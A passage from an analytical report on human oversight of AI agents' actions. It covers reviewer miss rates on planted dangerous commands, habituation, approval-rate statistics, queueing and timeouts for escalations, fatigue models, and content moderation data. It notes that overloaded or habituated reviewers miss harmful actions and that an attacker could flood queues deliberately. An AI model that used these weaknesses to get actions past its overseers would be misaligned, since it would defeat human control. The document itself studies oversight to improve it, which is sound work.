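$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})} \; > \; \frac{1-h}{h} \cdot \frac{D}{L}$$

With the earlier invented costs of 20 and 10,000 dollars, the threshold falls by a factor of 500, from 105 to 0.21, so this reviewer should refuse unless the request looks positively safe. A person who answers prompts all day and never learns about a miss has little reason to lower their threshold toward 0.21.

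Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student at 10% prevalence, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If three reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, a majority vote would catch about 5%, while letting any one reviewer block the action would catch just over 35%. Real reviewers share the same expectations, so their errors would overlap and the gain from letting any one of them block would be smaller.

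Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. An approval prompt encourages the same deference because the agent has already selected the action as the next sensible step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with use, because people who delegate work lose the skills they need to check it. Their position paper relies mostly on research about earlier kinds of automation.

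The agent studies can't fully separate habituation, low prevalence and automation bias. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has grown used to them, has learned that dangerous commands are rare, and has seen the agent be right 50 times. All three effects therefore predict the fall from 17% to 5%.

But habituation *within the session* can explain only some of the misses. Testers approved 83% of dangerous commands even early on, compared with 95% later, so whatever caused most of the misses was present almost from the start. The testers might have brought a habit of approving from other work, trusted the agent, or felt that nothing was at stake.

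Some reviewers may not have understood the command. Of the 290 user reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Knowledge mattered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where self-rated beginners resolved 16.7% of hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference there. Confusion was probably a smaller factor with Anthropic's planted commands, which the company describes as clearly dangerous.

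Dissanayake and colleagues also found evidence that people stay alert only briefly after seeing checks fail. In tasks straight after one where the checks had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The result fits habituation and low prevalence equally well, because a visible failure would both restore attention and raise the rate of defects that people expect. Varying the share of planted dangerous commands while keeping the number of prompts constant would distinguish the two explanations.

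### What does an approval rate prove?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier engineering post, and 97% according to the August 2026 one. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic may well be right, but the approval rate alone is very weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

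Let $r$ be the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, with $m$ again as the miss rate. The approval rate is

$$A = (1-h)(1-r) + hm$$

Very different reviewers can reach the same $A$:

| Reviewer | Harmful share of requests | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches all harm but is a little fussy | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0% | 97% |
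| Misses as much as Anthropic's testers | 0.1% | 3.0% | 86.4% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | any | 3% | 97% | 97% |

In the second and third rows, ten of the 10,000 requests are harmful. The fussy reviewer approves none of them and the inattentive reviewer approves about nine, but that difference changes the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

An approval rate can prove that a reviewer misses things only if harmful requests outnumber refusals. Since the reviewer refuses a share $1-A$ of all requests, they can't have caught more harm than that:

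$$m \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{h}$$

If 10% of requests were harmful, a 97% approval rate would mean that reviewers approved at least 70% of the harmful ones. If 3% or fewer were harmful, reviewers could have rejected all of them, so the approval rate wouldn't show whether they missed any.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals more than halved, which could mean that users became careless or that the agent proposed fewer unwanted actions. The group of people answering prompts may also have changed, because some users had switched the prompts off.

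Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which makes it less plausible that they are simply passive. But rejecting a plan usually doesn't mean that it is dangerous. The user may prefer another approach or notice that the agent misunderstood the task, and a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. The correct refusal rate for permission prompts could still be 3%, or much less.

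Reviewers' own accounts don't settle whether they stop dangerous requests. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. When a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they look more closely. That is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, although the testers were different people in a different setting.

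In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence was a particularly bad guide to whether they had caught a hidden defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The clearest difference was in time, at 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

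Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that an institution's claim about how much people supervise an agent should fail if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". Timestamped logs could show this in clear cases, such as when someone approved a 20-line script in half a second. They can't show that a reviewer considered the request, because someone who approved it slowly may have been away from their desk.

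A seeded test avoids the problem by placing a known bad case in the queue without executing it. All the planted cases are bad ($h = 1$), so every approval is a miss and the approval rate equals the miss rate. This is why the 910 approvals in Anthropic's experiment are much more informative about the miss rate than millions of approvals in ordinary use.

Measuring one reviewer this way takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The cases also have to resemble the harm the guard is meant to prevent. A reviewer might catch every command that wipes a disk and still approve deleting remote branches when the user meant local ones.

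The alternative is to follow up on approved actions and count how many caused harm. This measures harm directly, but it needs many approvals if harm is rare, and some damage takes months to surface. It also gives no information about refused requests, since those actions never ran.

### Habituation or earned trust?

The same ambiguity affects the best long-run data on people who review agents' work, which comes from pull requests (proposed code changes that someone reviews before they join a project). Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in public repositories between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and compared the tenths across all reviewers.

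| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews, 61% in the first tenth and 52% in the last, contained comments but no verdict. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same. Even in the last tenth, the approval rate was less than half the rate for permission prompts.

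Yu and colleagues checked several innocent explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller over the period. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general. In January they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those by people in the same repositories, but by June the approval rate for agents' pull requests was ten points higher than the rate for people's.

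They conclude that the best explanation is habituation, with reviewers approving by reflex as their workload grew. Their main evidence is that reviewers who moved toward approval also commented less (rank correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as deeply.

This argument isn't convincing, because the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as on how hard the reviewer looks. If the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, producing much the same correlation.

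Latency doesn't show whether reviewers were rushing either. The median time from the agent opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, but this includes the time the pull request spent waiting. The median could have risen because the backlog grew, even if reviewers spent less time on each pull request.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 people, complicates the habituation account. It found no steady decline in the technical specificity of comments or in how often they contained a concrete request. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. So although reviewers wrote fewer comments, the comments stayed about as substantial. The reviewers may have stayed attentive and found fewer problems, or they may have approved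 some pull requests without reading them and examined the others properly.

Trust might have been justified, because the agents received updates during 2025 and each team may have learned which tasks to give them. The weak effect of the calendar date counts against general improvement in the agents, but it is only slight evidence against better task selection, because a team's skill at choosing tasks would grow with its own experience.

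Reviewers approved 145 more pull requests per 1,000 in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Defect data could decide between the two readings of this rise. The share of approved changes that later had to be fixed or reverted should have stayed level or fallen if the trust was justified, and risen if reviewers had stopped looking. Neither paper has this data, and both acknowledge the gap. The reviews also date from a period when agents were much less capable, so the right amount of trust has probably changed since.

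### From approving to interrupting

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in more of their sessions but also interrupt it more often. Their less frequent use of approvals therefore does not necessarily mean they supervise it less. Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does from the user's message until it stops.

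Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Interviews with 17 experienced developers support this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found that these developers supervise agents in at least four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The 39% rejection rate for plans also fits, since a user who has disputed the plan has less reason to check each step. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary.

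It is less clear how much protection the interruptions provide. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and 91% of their turns run without interruption. Some of the increase in interruptions is almost automatic, because a user who approves every action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings steer new users toward approvals.

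Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

So the drop in manual approvals overstates how much supervision has declined, at least for software, where users can test the result and usually undo a bad edit. This is less reassuring for the actions that a fail-closed guard is meant to hold, such as sending an email to a customer, which the user can't undo even if they notice the mistake ten seconds later.

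## What happens when escalations exceed what reviewers can handle?

Overloaded reviewers can run out of time, so requests wait or expire, or run out of attention, so they answer every request but stop catching the harmful ones. Standard queueing theory describes the time limit well, but most of the work on the attention limit is simulation.

### How close to capacity can a queue run?

Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' working time that incoming cases take up. If $\lambda$ cases arrive per hour and each of $k$ reviewers can decide $\mu$ cases per hour, utilisation is $\rho = \lambda / (k\mu)$.

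If the 2,019 daily cases from the base-rate example all arrive during one six-hour shift, reviewers receive 336.5 an hour. Twelve reviewers who take two minutes per case can decide 360 an hour, so utilisation is about 93% and staffing looks adequate.

Cases still have to wait, because they arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save up a quiet minute for a busy one. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. With $A = \lambda/\mu$, the version in the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) simplifies to

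$$P_{\text{wait}} = \left[\,1 + (1-\rho)\,\frac{k!}{A^k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{A^j}{j!}\,\right]^{-1}$$

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), which applies the same model to computer servers, derives the waiting time $W$ from it:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{k\mu-\lambda}, \qquad P(W>t) = P_{\text{wait}}\; e^{-(k\mu-\lambda)t}$$

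For the twelve reviewers, this gives:

| Volume | Utilisation | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,019 cases | 93% | 1.9 minutes | 11% |
| 5% more | 98% | 8.3 minutes | 53% |
| 10% more | 103% | grows without limit | eventually all |

A 5% rise in volume more than quadruples the average wait, and a 10% rise exceeds capacity. Even the original volume exceeds capacity if one reviewer calls in sick, because the remaining eleven can decide only 330 cases an hour. A thirteenth reviewer would cut the average wait at the original volume to about 35 seconds and keep it under two and a half minutes with 10% more cases.

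Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a simpler formula that shows why waits rise so steeply. It treats the whole team as one server that takes an average time $\tau$ per case:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+s^2}{2} \cdot \tau$$

The first factor is 4 at 80% utilisation, 14 at the example's 93%, and 53 after the 5% rise. In the second, $s$ is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. If most requests take 20 seconds and a few take half an hour, $s$ is large and the average wait is longer. Bursts of arrivals also lengthen waits, and agents probably produce bursts, since one task can set off dozens of requests. The waits in the table are therefore probably too short for a real queue of agent requests.

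One shift is also too short for the worst of these averages to build up. At 98% utilisation, if the queue starts empty, cases would wait about four minutes on average over the first six hours, roughly half the long-run figure. At 103%, the team would end the shift with at least 61 undecided cases on average. If each day's team takes over the cases left from the day before and the volume stays high, the backlog would pass 1,200 cases after 20 shifts, more than three hours of work for all twelve people.

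Large teams can run closer to capacity than small ones without making as many cases wait. In the textbook's table, only 16% of arrivals wait in a system with 527 servers at 95% utilisation. In the example, 76% of cases wait at 93% utilisation. A company that splits its reviewers into small specialist queues therefore needs more spare time in each queue.

### What a timeout does to an overloaded queue

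Many approval systems set a deadline for the reviewer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that agents can stall indefinitely without one. It recommends trying a second reviewer or using a safe default, typically blocking the action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires each escalation rule to declare a "reversibility window", bases the permitted delay on that window, and denies the action if the queue is too slow.

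Under a fail-closed guard, then, overload turns into denials. If the twelve reviewers have five minutes to start on each request and the system removes requests that expire, the same queueing model gives these results:

| Volume | Requests denied without review |
|---|---|
| 2,019 cases | 0.8% |
| 5% more | 2.1% |
| 10% more | 4.4% |
| Twice as many | 47% |

Far fewer requests expire than would wait over five minutes without a timeout, because each expired request shortens the line for those behind it. A small overload is therefore tolerable. At twice the volume, however, the guard denies nearly half of all escalated actions without review, and about 99% of those denied actions are harmless. Reviewers are also no better at finding harmful actions among the rest.

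Mass denial can start at a much lower volume if expired requests stay in the reviewers' queue. With 10% more requests than planned, the queue grows by about ten an hour, and the wait passes five minutes after roughly three hours. From then on, reviewers who work in order of arrival keep opening requests that have already expired, so the guard denies almost everything even though the reviewers are busy.

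Denied agents may also try again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how unrestricted retries in software systems add load when capacity has fallen. Repeated escalations would add to reviewers' load in the same way. If 90% of expired requests came back as new ones, 370 original requests an hour would grow to about 460. An agent that switches to an action the guard allows would reduce the load instead, so the instructions sent with a timeout denial can affect how many requests reviewers receive.

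With a guard that approves on timeout, it is the number of actions running without review that rises with the overload.

### Should a busy queue change the threshold?

The cost rule for escalation used a fixed cost per review, $c$. In a busy queue, each new case also delays the cases behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this delay by adding to the labour cost a congestion cost that rises faster as the queue grows.

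The delay an extra case causes for other cases can cost more than the reviewer's pay for handling it, well before the queue is full. In the example at 93% utilisation, the Erlang C formula implies that one extra case adds roughly 35 minutes to the combined wait of the others, although its own expected wait is under two minutes. If an hour of waiting costs 10 dollars, that delay costs about 6 dollars, three times the 2 dollars paid for the review.

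Adding the congestion cost to $c$ narrows the range in which the guard should ask. With the earlier invented costs (10,000 dollars for a harmful action and 20 for a wrong denial) and a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful actions, the range changes as follows:

| Congestion cost per case | Asking is cheapest if the chance of harm is between |
|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0.02% and 1.8% |
| 6 dollars | 0.09% and 1.2% |
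| 12 dollars | 0.16% and 0.59% |
| 16 dollars or more | never |

In the example, the average flagged action has a 0.94% chance of harm. The guard should send it to a person on a normal day and deny it when the congestion cost reaches 12 dollars.

Both cut-offs move, which is awkward for a fail-closed guard, because raising the lower one makes the guard allow actions it would have held when reviewers were less busy. An operator who doesn't want this can keep the lower cut-off fixed and let only the upper one fall, but the guard will then deny more actions.

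The most developed work on this problem comes from content moderation. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a platform where a model first decides whether each new post stays up and then whether to send it to a person. Each type of post has an expected loss $v$ per period if the model's decision stands, and a lifetime $T$ after which the post no longer matters. With $Q$ posts of that type already waiting, their algorithm sends another one to review only if

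$$\beta \, v \, T \;\ge\; Q$$

The left side is the loss that a review could avoid, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, and the right side represents the delay that the new post would cause. When the queue is longer, the avoidable loss must therefore be larger to justify a review. The algorithm needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing.

A simple example in the paper shows why fixed thresholds fail. One post of the same type arrives every period, and the reviewer can finish only half of them. A fixed threshold must send either every post or none. If it sends none, the reviewer sits idle. If it sends all of them, the queue grows until posts are no longer relevant by the time the reviewer reaches them. In both cases, the excess loss over an ideal benchmark grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, it grows only with the square root of the lifetime.

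They also simulated 500,000 periods in which staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. Posts were of two types, usually harmless and borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the paper's formula for $\beta$, the rule sends a usually harmless post to review only if at most one of its type is waiting, and a borderline post only if at most five of its type are. The rule's excess loss stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that was given the current arrival rates and staffing levels.

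This result only partly applies to a guard. While a post waits for review, the model's guess determines whether it stays up, so a harmful post can do damage in the meantime. A fail-closed guard holds the action instead, so delay slows the agent's legitimate work but doesn't let harmful actions through. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, which overstates the value of a review.

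Congestion can also keep the system from learning. In another of their examples, text posts are evenly split between harmful and harmless, and 95% of videos are harmful. The text queue is always longer, so the scheduler never selects a video for review. With no reviewed videos to learn from, the model leaves every video up. Their remedy gives priority to cases the model is unsure how to classify, one at a time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the same difficulty for language models that send uncertain answers to experts. Its algorithm has to use the experts' answers to learn how far to trust the model's confidence, but those answers exist only for deferred cases and arrive late when the queue is long.

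A system can also stay within reviewers' capacity by tolerating more errors. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that lists the plausible labels for each case and refers the case to a person unless the list contains exactly one label. If too many cases go to people, the system raises its permitted error rate, which shortens the lists and reduces referrals. A guard that worked this way would decide more cases by itself when it was busiest. No request would time out, so the operator might not notice the looser standard unless someone monitored the permitted error rate.

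### Do reviewers hurry when the queue grows?

Reviewers can also cope with an overload by working faster. The twelve reviewers in the example could handle 10% more cases at the same utilisation by spending 109 seconds on each instead of 120. Waiting times would look normal, so nobody would have a reason to report a problem.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response. In their model, the chance that an error survives a review of length $x$ is

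$$p(x) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa x}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance with no review, $p_\infty$ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and $\kappa$ measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review catches less than the one before but delays the rest of the queue. As the queue grows, the best policy in the model is to leave more of the lower-risk outputs unchecked and spend less time on the others.

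Missed errors then return to the same team as repair work, so its queue can grow even though each review takes less time. This would happen with agents if the people who approve actions also clean up after the bad ones.

The direct evidence that load makes reviewers less accurate is much weaker than the theory. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. This is a single error, known because it had serious consequences, and the radiologist might have made it on a quiet day too. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but by then they had answered more prompts, which doesn't mean more were waiting. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who missed hidden defects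 took less time, which fits the idea that hurrying causes misses, although nobody there was working through a queue.

A better test would give reviewers the same cases at different arrival rates. The effect wouldn't need to be large to matter. If hurrying raised the miss rate from 10% to 20% in the example, about two more harmful actions would run each day, at a hypothetical cost of $20,000, compared with $360 for another reviewer for the shift.

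### Can more oversight make a system less safe?

Reviewers can keep up with their queue and still become too tired to pay attention. In June 2026, Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* argued that, beyond some point, sending more actions to a tiring reviewer increases the number of dangerous ones that get through.

The argument starts from the 125 hand-labelled coding actions and the lopsided penalties that made escalating almost everything look cheapest. The full cost table is:

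| Correct label | Actions | Penalty if allowed | Penalty if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

These labels are one person's judgement. To see how contestable they are, Turan had language models relabel the actions while playing three personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well with each other (a two-rater kappa of 0.71), but the pragmatic persona agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

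Turan concludes that no single correct label exists for whether an action is risky. That may be true, but the kappa is weak evidence for it. The personas were instructed to differ in risk tolerance, so the kappa partly measures how differently the prompts described them. Human reviewers from the same company, with a shared policy, might agree much more.

The cost table assumes that escalating a dangerous action is enough to stop it. Turan then replaces this with a reviewer who gets tired. After $\ell$ escalations, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

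$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each case until it reaches a floor of 20%, 40 cases later. With $C = 25$, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th case and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

The simulation varies the guard's threshold. Allowing more actions means that the guard itself misses more dangerous ones, and escalating more means that the reviewer does. The best escalation rate lies in between:

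| Cases before fatigue starts ($C$) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to FALCON, a system from Zhang and colleagues in April 2026. FALCON decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image in a series. Its simulated people become more accurate during a short warm-up, then less accurate along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one of the four datasets, their accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100%, and fell to a low of 40% to 50%. FALCON tracks how many images the person has already handled and learns by trial and error when to send them another, within a limit on human work.

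FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of work between AI and person. Part of this advantage was built into the test, because the simulated people got tired and the earlier methods assume that human accuracy never changes. But FALCON also did best when the simulated person stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, so its handling of fatigue may not explain the whole advantage. No real person took part in either set of fatigue simulations.

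### Does the argument survive a more realistic reviewer?

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the formula for $r(\ell)$ alone implies that 61%, 52% and 36% of them get through at full escalation for the three values of $C$. The simulation gives 69%, 57% and 39%, which adds little beyond the effect of the order in which the actions happened to arrive.

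The order in which the reviewer sees actions matters a great deal. If the reviewer sees the actions with the highest risk scores first, one more low-scoring escalation goes to the end of the line, where it can't tire the reviewer before any riskier case. If that action is dangerous, the reviewer still has at least a 20% chance of catching it, whereas a guard that allows it has none. In the model, escalating everything in this order is therefore at least as safe as escalating at any lower rate. Real agents propose actions throughout the day and can't wait for someone to sort them, so operators can only partly achieve this ordering. But the supposed harm from extra oversight comes from harmless cases that arrive before dangerous ones, and operators can change some of that order without escalating less.

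The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. If the catch rate falls in a straight line between those values and then stays at 5%, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches about 6 of the 83 that need approval or blocking. If a perfect guard escalates only those 83, the reviewer catches about 7. There is still a best escalation rate, but choosing it helps very little because the reviewer misses most dangerous actions from the start.

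That comparison is probably too pessimistic. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set are dangerous, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. A reviewer could also rightly approve many of the 83, such as a command that discards unpushed work the user wants gone. The simulation counts every dangerous action that a tired reviewer fails to catch as a failure, so it may overstate the harm.

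The general claim is more believable than the 64% to 72% range. If attention declines with use, every harmless request a reviewer sees makes the next harmful one slightly more likely to get through, and a guard's escalation rule should account for that added risk. The right escalation rate depends on how fast attention declines, how well the guard ranks actions by risk and how many actions are harmful. An operator who applied the 64% figure to ordinary work, where almost every action is harmless, would send 128,000 of the example company's 200,000 daily actions to people.

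Under the assumed curve, reviewers would miss many harmful actions even at a 1% escalation rate. Each of the twelve reviewers would decide about 168 cases per shift. With $C = 50$, each would reach the 20% floor at the 90th case, three hours in, and together they would miss about 9 of the day's 19 harmful actions. With $C = 10$, they would miss about 13. In both cases, utilisation would be 93% and the average wait under two minutes, so an operator who watched only the queue would not notice the problem. An attacker could also deliberately cause either kind of overload by triggering many harmless requests.

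## What do content moderation queues show?

Social media platforms have staffed review queues on a scale that no operator of AI agents has reached. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months on what they removed, how often software made the decision, and how many moderators they employ. A common template for these reports took effect in July 2025, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

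### How a platform routes a post

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated check. One limits how fast an account can act, another matches posts against known violations, and the third uses AI models to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, the software leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it, or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also get posts that users have reported. Meta ranks cases for review by severity, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule.

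How much the software decides by itself varies enormously with the type of violation. These are Facebook's removals of ordinary posts (not ads or accounts) in the EU in the first half of 2025, after Meta's January decision to require more confidence before some removals:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Restorations per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27 |
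| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16 |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35 |

Whether a message is bullying or a threat depends on who is talking to whom, so it makes sense that people decide most of those removals. The branch deletion that opened this report is similar, because the command looks the same whether or not the user meant to include the remote copies. Appeals against removals for bullying and threats succeed less often than appeals over nudity, which might mean that people made fewer mistakes than the software. It might also mean that the second reviewer of a bullying case tends to agree with the first because the rule is vague.

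The routing resembles an agent guard's choice to allow, deny or escalate, but most posts are already public while they wait for review, so the queue usually fails open. Unlike an agent that has sent an email, a platform can also reverse many of its mistakes. It can restore a wrongly removed post or take down one it missed, although it can't undo the views.

Commercial content is a closer match. Meta checks each ad when the advertiser places the order. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), Google Shopping takes most of its actions before the public sees the listing.

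### How many decisions per moderator?

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in the common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, and the performance they reported for their automated systems. Precision is the share of the software's actions that were correct, and recall is the share of violations it caught.

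| Platform | Actions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| X | 20.9 million | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 84% | 94% | 95% |
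| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 99% | 98% | 87% |

Even the action counts are unreliable. Platforms must also file a statement about each decision in a public database, so the number of statements should match the number of actions they report. Facebook's two counts differ by only 7%, but YouTube reported about 30 million actions and filed statements for 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams with different readings of the rules produce the two sets of data.

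TikTok has the most usable recent figures for workload. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators, according to Social Media Today. The remaining 6.1 million or so removals involved a person. That is about 1,640 per moderator over six months, or 13 a day assuming 125 working days.

The real caseload must be higher, because moderators also review posts that they leave up. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 notices from users alleging illegal content. People handled all of them except duplicates that reused an earlier decision, and about 19% of the notices led to a removal or restriction. If TikTok's moderators also acted on one case in five, they would each see nearly 70 a day, but this is a guess based on a different company and a different kind of queue.

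Moderators who handle such notices find something to act on in 19% of them, about twenty times the 0.9% of cases that were harmful in the earlier example of an agent guard's queue. They should therefore suffer much less from the low-prevalence effect. Evidence that moderators stay attentive wouldn't show that people reviewing agents' actions can do the same.

The same calculation doesn't work for the other large platforms. Google reports over 8,600 full-time-equivalent YouTube moderators, but they work worldwide, while the action counts cover only the EU. YouTube reports that it detected 98.8% of violations automatically in the first half of 2025, but a person may still have made the decision. Meta has one pool of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, which includes people who read Spanish and Portuguese posts from other continents.

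TikTok's total has fallen by 41% since October 2024, when it reported 6,354 moderators for the EU. Meta's fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two reports in 2026, as Social Media Today noted.

Content moderation queues turn cases around quickly. In the first half of 2025, Facebook's median time to act on a user's legal notice was 9.2 hours, and the median time to decide an appeal across Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. Both figures include waiting time, so they don't measure how long anyone spent looking at a post. Medians also don't show how long the slower half of cases took. A nine-hour delay would be tolerable for an agent that runs overnight, but too long for one whose user is at the keyboard.

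### Wrong compared with what?

YouTube's row in the table shows 98.9% accuracy and a recall of nearly zero, which can occur together when violations are rare. If all three figures in the row describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. The low recall probably means that YouTube's software seldom removes a video without human involvement, not that violations stay up. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a guard, because nearly all actions are harmless and a guard that allowed everything would score almost perfectly.

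The choice of denominator matters just as much, because an operator could truthfully report very different error rates for the same guard. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, but at about one in ten of the posts that Meta removed. The gap was wider at Google Shopping, where appeals overturned less than 0.05% of all automated actions but 71% of the actions that merchants appealed and Google had finished reconsidering.

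Platforms also compare their decisions with different things:

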